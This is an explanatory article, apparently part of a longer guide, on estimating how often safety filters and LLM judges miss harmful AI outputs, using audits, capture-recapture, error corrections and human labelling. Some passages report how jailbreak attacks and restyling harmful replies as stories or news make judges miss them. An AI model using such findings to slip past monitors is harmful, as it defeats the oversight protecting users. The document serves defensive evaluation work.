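Wei and colleagues tested several versions of the method on 1.7 million comments, and the best needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. Wei and colleagues recommend dividing the comments by score into groups of equal size, then labeling a small pilot sample from every group to decide where further labels would help most. When toxic comments were rarer, adding more groups no longer helped. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain in a simulation for a tool that picks out passages about wages from interviews with firms. Sampling 60 passages from each of ten score groups cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

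Pinterest uses the full calculation, from audited passes to a miss rate, for a different purpose. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that screens for low-quality content. Items with low scores pass automatically, and reviewers see the rest. The system records each passed item's chance of being audited and uses it to weight the audit results. In production, the model passed 42 percent of items, with an estimated miss rate of 13.2 percent.

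That system receives only items that cheaper models couldn't settle, so the 13.2 percent excludes low-quality items that those models let through. Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights, which steadies the estimate but can lower it, because the largest weights belong to items that looked safe. In the last row of the table, capping weights at 10 would reduce the estimate from 200 misses to 160.

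### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many failures a filter misses. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what fraction of a second catch is marked. For a filter, a second detector provides the second catch. Suppose the filter catches 600 failures and the second detector catches 400, of which the filter also caught 300. The filter's recall on the second detector's catches is 300 ÷ 400, or 75 percent. If the two detect failures independently, the filter's recall on all failures is also 75 percent, so the estimated total is 600 ÷ 0.75, or 800 failures, of which the filter missed 200.

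With this method, reviewers only have to confirm that the flagged outputs are harmful, and don't have to read the apparently safe ones. But it relies on another independence assumption, and it undercounts harmful outputs if the two detectors tend to miss the same ones. If there were 200 more harmful outputs that neither detector could recognise, none of the three counts would change. The estimate would still be 25 percent, but the true miss rate would be 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40 percent. More detectors can help to model the overlap, but they can't reveal harmful outputs that all of them miss.

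In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used a second detector to audit a live filter. The filter screens users' messages to Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and shows crisis resources when it finds them. Although this filter doesn't check the model's outputs, its misses can be counted the same way. A language model judged 20,000 conversations. Clinicians reviewed those that the model had flagged but the filter had not, and confirmed 80 misses. In 77 of them, the chatbot had offered crisis resources on its own.

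The filter had also flagged 456 of the conversations the language model flagged. If all of those were real cases, the filter missed 80 of 536, or 15 percent. But the clinicians didn't review those 456, and many were probably false alarms. In a separate random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found 6 real cases. At that rate, there would be 200 among the 20,000 conversations, with a 95 percent interval from 74 to 432. The 80 known misses would then be 40 percent of all cases, or about 19 percent if there were 432 cases.

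Any cases that both detectors missed would add to the 80. The random sample contained none, since the language model had flagged all 6 real cases in it. But with only 6 cases, the exact confidence interval for the share of real cases the model flags extends down to 54 percent.

### Prevalence on social media

Social-media companies have run audits of this kind for years. YouTube's violative view rate is the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google commissioned and paid for, describes how YouTube divides views into four groups by the video's risk score and a fifth for videos without a score. Each day, reviewers check thousands of sampled views, and YouTube adjusts the size of each group's sample using results from the previous 90 days. For the five quarters from early 2020 to early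 2021, the rate was between 0.17 and 0.20 percent, with a margin of error of 0.015 percentage points or less.

Barnett also works through a hypothetical day with 4,000 sampled views. The lowest-risk group makes up 80 percent of all views, and only 0.05 percent of its views break the rules. It still gets about half the sample, which is justified because it contains a fifth of all violating views and contributes about half of the estimate's variance. The standard error is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a plain random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 1.7 times as many views to match that precision.

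Meta publishes similar figures, which it calls prevalence. Reviewers for different languages and regions label a sample of the content that people saw (Kantor, 2020, *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*). Hate speech made up 0.10 percent of views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020.

Prevalence corresponds to residual risk, not to the miss rate, so it can change even if the filter doesn't. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16 percent of views in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026 because of real-world events. More violent posts would raise prevalence even if Meta caught the same share of them.

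To turn prevalence into a miss rate, the operator also needs to know how much harm the filter stopped, counted in the same unit. This is difficult on social media, where nobody knows how many views a removed post would have had. It is easier for a chatbot, because most replies have a single reader, so the operator can count both catches and misses in outputs.

### Zero misses, repeated prompts and products

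A filter often misses nothing in a small test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent failures is (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5 percent when m is about 3 ÷ n. The rule of three uses this value as a one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate. With no misses, the limit is about 1 percent after 300 failures and about 10 percent after 30. The upper end of an exact two-sided 95 percent interval is slightly higher, about 3.7 ÷ n.

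When calculating an upper limit on a filter's miss rate, n must be the number of cases the filter should catch, not the number of outputs read. In the random sample of 600 conversations with Ash, every person at risk had received crisis resources, and Stamatis and colleagues put the upper limit for cases without help at 0.5 percent of all conversations. Only 6 of the 600 were real cases, so the upper limit on the share of real cases that go without help is 39 percent.

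The failures also have to be independent, and several replies to the same prompt usually aren't. If the filter misses one of them, it will probably miss others. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, from 0 for unrelated verdicts to 1 for identical verdicts within each prompt. With k failures from each prompt,

effective number of failures = total failures ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × intraclass correlation)

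Suppose 300 failures come from 30 prompts, ten from each, and the correlation within a prompt is 0.69. This value is illustrative and comes from the success of attacks on a model, not from a filter's misses. The 300 failures then give as much information as 300 ÷ 7.21, or about 42, independent ones. If the filter misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is 7 percent, rather than the 1 percent it would be for 300 independent failures.

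A prompt filter gives one verdict per prompt, so the correlation is 1 and the 300 failures give only as much information as 30 independent ones. An output filter's correlation is harder to estimate, and a test without misses gives no information about it. The cautious choice is to count prompts instead of outputs. An operator planning such a test should add new prompts before collecting more replies to old ones.

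Misses can also cluster by user. One persistent attacker might account for all 200 misses in the example. A random audit would still give a valid interval for that month's million outputs, but the next month that person may be gone, or ten others may have copied the technique. An interval for future traffic has to allow for this, for instance by treating each user's outputs as one unit.

An audit of live traffic estimates residual risk directly. In the first example it is 200 misses per million outputs, with an interval from 5 to 1,113. Before launch, an operator more often has to multiply a failure rate by an own-failure miss rate, and both are uncertain. If the two estimates come from separate samples, their errors combine roughly as

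(relative error of the risk)² = (relative error of the failure rate)² + (relative error of the miss rate)²

where the relative error is the standard error divided by the estimate.

Suppose one test finds 100 failures in a million outputs, so the estimated failure rate has a relative error of 10 percent. In a second test, the filter misses 30 of 100 failures, so the estimated miss rate has a relative error of 15 percent. The residual risk is 30 per million with a relative error of 18 percent, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 21 to 43 per million. Multiplying the two lower limits together and the two upper limits together would give 17 to 49, which is wider than necessary.

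Further testing reduces the combined error most when it targets the less certain factor. Quadrupling the size of the first test would cut the combined error from 18 to 16 percent, while quadrupling the second would cut it to 13 percent. The formula covers only chance error, not the error from testing the two factors on different prompts or models.

### Traffic that nobody may read

Auditing passed outputs means reading the conversations of people who aren't suspected of anything. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company left out users who don't let it use their data, removed identifying details automatically, and published only aggregate results. Stamatis and colleagues likewise used only conversations from people who had agreed to share them for research.

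These limits protect users but leave a gap in the audit. Someone planning to misuse a model has good reason to opt out, and no interval computed from the remaining conversations covers that person's outputs. The filter still runs on everyone's traffic, so the operator can compare how often it flags users who opted out and users who didn't. A much higher rate among those who opted out would suggest that the audited conversations are unrepresentative. Similar rates would be weaker evidence that they are representative, because the two groups might still differ in the outputs that the filter passes.

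OpenAI points out that outside auditors have less access to representative conversations than developers do. When it used public conversations from WildChat to predict how often its models misbehave in production, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private traffic.

Using language models to label items reduces how much people have to read. Pinterest's system labels most sampled items this way and sends a random subset to human reviewers.

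### What to report

A miss rate from live traffic is hard to interpret without the counts behind it. The table lists what a report should state and, where possible, gives the values from the example with 5,000 sampled outputs.

| What to state | In the example |
|---|---|
| Traffic covered | one million outputs, with the dates and the share of users excluded |
| System | versions of the guarded model and the filter, the system prompt, the tools and the filter's threshold |
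| Flagged outputs | 1,000 flagged, 1,000 reviewed, 600 harmful |
| Passed outputs | 999,000 passed, 5,000 sampled, 1 harmful |
| Sampling | random, every passed output with the same chance; otherwise the chances for each score group |
| Own-failure miss rate | 25%, exact 95% interval 1–65% |
| Residual risk | 200 per million outputs, interval 5–1,113 |
| Repetition | how many different users and prompts the 601 harmful outputs came from |
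| Definition of harm | the policy and its date, and who or what applied it |

The last row matters for comparisons over time. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that YouTube's violative view rate rose slightly when YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025. The rise came from the broader definition of a violation. A filter's miss rate can jump in the same way when its operator adds a category of harm the filter hasn't learned to recognise.

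## What if the judge that labels failures is wrong too?

The reference judge is often a language model because people can't read a million outputs. It makes mistakes too, and unlike verification bias, these mistakes remain even if the judge labels every output.

### How judge errors change the miss rate

Suppose the guarded model produces 100 harmful outputs and the filter misses 30 of them. The judge labels 95 percent of the 70 caught outputs as harmful, but only half of the 30 missed ones. By the judge's labels, there are then 66.5 catches and 15 misses, so the miss rate appears to be 15 ÷ 81.5, or 18 percent, instead of the true 30 percent.

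The model also produces 10,000 safe outputs. If the judge labels 1 percent of these as harmful and the filter passes 98 of those 100, they look like 98 more misses and 2 more catches. The miss rate now appears to be 62 percent.

| | Caught by the filter | Missed by the filter | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Failures that the judge recognises | 66.5 | 15 | 18% |
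| The same, plus mislabelled safe outputs | 68.5 | 113 | 62% |

When the judge only overlooks failures and never mislabels safe outputs, the size of the bias follows from a simple formula:

apparent misses ÷ apparent catches = (true misses ÷ true catches) × (judge's recall on misses ÷ judge's recall on catches)

A judge that overlooked half of the failures the filter caught and half of those it missed would still give the correct miss rate of 30 percent. The estimate is too low when the judge overlooks a larger share of the failures that the filter misses. This will probably happen if the judge uses the same base model as the filter or similar training data. In the extreme case, an operator who used the filter as its own judge would find no misses.

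*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a reference test detects only half of the people who are ill. A new test that truly misses 20 percent of ill people also appears to miss 20 percent if the two tests make errors independently. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among ill people, the new test appears to miss only 4 percent.

False positives dominate when failures are rare, because the judge has far more safe outputs to mislabel. In the example, about one output in 100 is harmful. If only one in 10,000 were harmful, the same judge would produce about 10,000 false labels for every 81.5 correct ones, and the miss rate would appear to be 97 percent. That figure would almost entirely reflect the mislabelled safe outputs, 98 percent of which pass the filter. To keep false labels to a tenth of all "harmful" labels at that rate of harm, the judge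 could mislabel only about one safe output in 110,000.

A judge that resembles the filter can also label as harmful the same safe outputs that the filter wrongly flags, and these then count as catches. If the filter had flagged 60 of the 100 mislabelled outputs instead of 2, the estimated miss rate would be 30 percent, which would match the true rate only by coincidence.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows how much errors in the reference labels can change a classifier's measured miss rate, whether or not the classifier shares those errors. In one example, one case in ten is positive, the classifier misses 20 percent of the positives, and the reference labels are 90 percent accurate. The classifier appears to miss 50 percent if its errors are independent of those in the labels, and 6 percent if it repeats all of them.

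People can remove the false positives with little work by checking everything that the judge labels harmful. In the worked case, they would read about 180 outputs and discard 100, which lowers the estimated miss rate from 62 to 18 percent. They would not find the 15 misses that the judge overlooked, because those are among the more than 9,900 outputs that it labelled safe.

### How often safety judges are wrong

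*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March 2026, compares four safety judges with human labels. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, either directly or with one of four attacks. People rated the replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then selected 2,746 replies so that half of those from each pairing of model and attack were harmful. On these, the judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the reply. On direct requests, one judge correctly labeled 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model.

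These accuracies don't apply to ordinary outputs, because people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. The study therefore left out harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, and can't be used to estimate any judge's overall miss rate. The selection also removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. Because StrongREJECT flagged everything in the balanced set, it would score exactly 50 percent there, however accurate it was on other replies.

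Changing the judges' thresholds would not fully fix their weakness on these disputed replies. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one between 48 and 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack.

The overlap between the judges' errors matters more for measuring a filter. When the other three judges were all wrong about a reply, the fourth was right only 17 to 30 percent of the time. One of the four, Llama Guard 3, is also a widely used filter. An evaluator who scored it against the other three would often count it as correct when all four were wrong. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

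The paper's sample counts are inconsistent. It gives the total as both 6,642 and 6,442, but only the first is the sum of the 2,370 replies that the researchers labelled and the 4,272 that they outsourced. It also counts 1,437 replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives their shares as 78 and 22 percent, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also reports fewer replies at each higher level of harm. The two harmless levels would then hold at least 40 percent of replies, so 22 percent is too low. If the counts are right, people agreed with only 22 percent of StrongREJECT's flags.

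False positives also accumulate when an evaluator draws many outputs per prompt. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison, it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it became the least successful once the researchers corrected for false positives.

Style alone can change a judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as news reports, stories or bullet points. A human annotator's labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels at least 99 percent of the time, but some judges missed many more of the harmful replies after the rewrite.

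| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original | As news | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% |

With only 50 harmful replies, the largest rise, 24 percentage points, is 12 replies. Bullet points made little difference.

Even if the judge and the filter both do worse on stories, the filter's measured miss rate need not be far off. Suppose ShieldGemma is the filter, the HarmBench classifier is the judge, and half of the failures are stories. If the two err independently within each style, ShieldGemma's miss rate would appear to be 58 percent instead of 60. To produce a bias as large as the one in the worked case, the judge and the filter would have to miss many of the same outputs, beyond what style explains. The overlap in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that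 this can happen.

Safety judges also disagree with each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports kappas of 0.47 and 0.48 for two pairs of safety judges, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer replies about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other judges did, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. The choice of judge therefore affects which kinds of failure a filter is tested on.

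Adding judges doesn't remove the errors they share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up of one Qwen3 model, and at 0.66 to 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, about half the mistakes on items every judge got wrong came from the same tendency to see contradictions where there were none.

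### Correcting for the judge's error rates

If an evaluator knows how often the judge errs, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true failure rate:

failure rate = (share labelled harmful − false-positive rate) ÷ (judge's recall − false-positive rate)

In the worked case, the judge labels 1.80 percent of all outputs harmful. It catches 81.5 percent of the failures and wrongly labels 1 percent of the safe outputs harmful. The formula gives (1.80 − 1) ÷ (81.5 − 1), or 0.99 percent, which is correct.

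To estimate the miss rate, we have to apply the formula separately to the outputs the filter flagged and the outputs it passed. Suppose the filter flags 200 of the 10,000 safe outputs and 70 harmful ones, so it flags 270 outputs in total and passes 9,830.

| | Failures among flagged outputs | Failures among passed outputs | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 68.5 | 113 | 62% |
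| Corrected with the judge's overall recall, 81.5% | 81.7 | 18.3 | 18% |
| Corrected with separate recalls, 95% and 50% | 70 | 30 | 30% |

The usual correction, in the second row, removes the false positives and gives the right total of 100 failures, but it assigns too many of them to the flagged outputs. It assumes that the judge recognises caught and missed failures equally well, which isn't true when the judge's errors are correlated with the filter's. The third row is correct, but it requires knowing the judge's recall on failures the filter missed. To measure that recall, people have to find such failures without relying on the judge.

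Medical researchers have found the same limitation. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) used simulations to evaluate two corrections to a test's estimated sensitivity. One, algebraically the same as the correction in the second row, was accurate when the test and the reference erred independently. Both failed when the errors were clearly correlated. The choice of correction can also change the estimate greatly. In data on a test for precancerous cells, the estimated sensitivity was 65 percent uncorrected, 50 percent with one correction and 89 percent with the other.

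The better correction could still give impossible results when fewer than 10 percent of people had the disease. In the worked case, a small error in the estimated false-positive rate would be enough to cause this. At a rate of 1 percent, the evaluator expects about 98 false labels among the 9,830 passed outputs and subtracts them from the 113 failure labels. At an estimated rate of 1.2 percent, the evaluator would subtract 118 and get a negative number of missed failures.

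Estimating the judge's error rates also adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025) recommend a confidence interval that accounts for both the main sample and the human-labelled outputs used to measure the judge. If people check 1,000 safe outputs and find that the judge mislabelled 10, the uncertainty in that error rate alone means the estimated failure rate of 0.99 percent could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.8 percent. By their formulas, hand-labelling a random sample would estimate the failure rate more precisely here than using the same number of human labels to calibrate the judge.

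The same uncertainty makes it hard to certify that a model is safe. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for showing that a failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test calculates the share of outputs the judge would label harmful if the failure rate were exactly at the limit, then lowers that share to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the judge has labelled 10,000 outputs, with its error rates measured on 1,000 safe outputs and 100 failures. By the paper's formula, the model would pass only if the judge labelled at most about 1.24 percent of the outputs harmful. To have an even chance of passing, a model would need a true failure rate of about 0.3 percent.

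### Judges that treat models differently

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same when the model or the outputs change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges used to check whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges correctly labelled 84 to 88 percent of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18 to 48 percent in the longest third. Error rates measured on short runs would therefore be badly wrong for an agent that works in long runs.

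In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case where using one model's calibration for two models produced an estimate that confidently favoured the wrong one. The judges marked the two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.09 for one model's answers, hardly better than guessing, and 0.38 for the other's. The correction formula divides by this number, so at 0.09, small errors in calibration become large errors in the result.

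Much smaller differences can mislead too. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system passes 2 percentage points more often than the old one. If the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a pass by the new version, the measured pass rate falls by a quarter of a point. The same kind of error could mislead an operator about whether a filter's miss rate rose or fell after a model update.

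Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality for each model being compared, with confidence intervals. For a filter, it would also make sense to report the judge's error rates separately for flagged and passed outputs.

### Adding human labels at random

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, combines many machine labels with a small set of human ones. It makes no assumption about what kinds of errors the machine makes. The judge labels everything, people label a random subset, and the difference between the two on that subset corrects the total:

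estimated rate = judge's rate on all outputs − average of (judge's label − human label) on the subset

Suppose people label a random tenth of the 9,830 outputs that the filter passed. On average, those 983 outputs include 9.8 safe ones that the judge labelled harmful and 1.5 harmful ones that it labelled safe. The judge therefore overcounts misses by 8.3 in the sample, or 83 across all 9,830 outputs. Subtracting 83 from the judge's count of 113 gives the correct 30 misses. To get the number of catches, we can apply the same correction to the flagged outputs or have people read all 270 of them.

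This works even if the judge and the filter miss exactly the same failures, because people also read outputs that the filter passed and the judge labeled safe. But the estimate is correct only on average, and it can be very imprecise when failures are rare. The table compares four ways of using 983 human labels on the passed outputs and gives their standard errors for the worked case.

| Use of the 983 human labels | Standard error of the estimated 30 misses |
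|---|---|
| Random subset, ignoring the judge | 16 |
| Random subset, prediction-powered inference | 32 |
| The same, with the judge's labels given the best weight | 16 |
| All 113 outputs that the judge labelled harmful, plus 870 of the rest at random | 12 |

Plain prediction-powered inference does worse here than ignoring the judge, because the judge makes more false labels than there are real misses. Each false label in the subset changes the estimate by ten outputs. A refined version multiplies the judge's labels by a weight, so a poor judge counts for less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the right weight makes the method at least as precise as using the human labels alone. With this judge, the weighted method is barely more precise than that.

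The last row does best because people check every output the judge labels harmful and use the rest of their time to look for failures it missed. The labels need the same weights as in an audit of live traffic. Ameur and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which people label mostly the cases where the judge's verdict is least informative, but every case has some chance of being selected. In their simulation with four agents, estimates corrected with a single pair of error rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, while random human audits kept the bias below 0.3 points.

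Ameur and colleagues also warn against checking the interval repeatedly and stopping once it looks good. Ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5 percent of 200 simulated audits with a check after every case. They describe wider intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks.

An evaluator could reasonably correct with the judge's error rates instead. Lee and colleagues point out that this correction still works if the human-labelled set contains a different share of harmful outputs from the main sample, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The evaluator can then reuse an older labelled set with many failures in it. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form needs human labels from the same population as the main sample. But Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge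 Evaluation* that it is more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples when both methods' assumptions hold.

Human labels on a random sample of outputs are usually the safer choice for measuring a filter's misses. An operator can make sure that the sample is random, but can't guarantee that the judge is equally good at recognising the failures the filter missed and the ones it caught.

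### When people disagree about harm

All of these methods treat human labels as correct, but people often disagree about which outputs are harmful, particularly in cases a filter gets wrong. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.55 for human annotators' safe-or-harmful labels on borderline prompts chosen from a strong filter's errors. The annotators agreed most on the prompts that were clearly safe or clearly harmful.

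A more detailed written definition may help. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares three people with three language models, all using the same definition. For non-violent crime, the people failed to agree unanimously on 301 conversations per 1,000, and the models on 84. For hate speech, the figures were 23 and 14. Some of the human disagreement arose because annotators mistakenly filed a conversation under only one category, such as financial harm, when it also belonged under non-violent crime.

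The models may share errors, so their greater consistency doesn't make them right. Models also sometimes disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of model annotators gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 percent of the items in BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

Some disagreements are about what should count as harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance with disclaimers as harmful, as well as malicious code that wouldn't run. A study concerned with practical help to an attacker might count neither. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, audited 135 replies and counted only the 13 that gave harmful help.

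Such choices can greatly change a filter's miss rate. Suppose 60 of the 100 failures in the worked case are fully compliant answers and the other 40 are partial answers. The filter misses 6 of the fully compliant answers and 24 of the partial ones. Its miss rate is 30 percent if partial answers count as harmful and 10 percent if they don't.

An evaluator should therefore settle the definition before seeing the filter's verdicts. Otherwise it is tempting to reexamine the misses and decide that some weren't so bad. If reviewers reclassified 15 of the 30 misses as safe without reconsidering the 70 catches, the miss rate would fall from 30 percent to 15 ÷ 85, or 18 percent. Evaluators can prevent this by hiding the filter's verdicts from the people who label the outputs, or by reviewing catches and misses together under the same rules.

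The rules should also cover split votes and cases where the judge gives no clear verdict, such as the requests for human review in Yang's study. If evaluators keep every annotator's rating instead of only the final label, they can recalculate the miss rate under a stricter or looser definition without relabelling the outputs.
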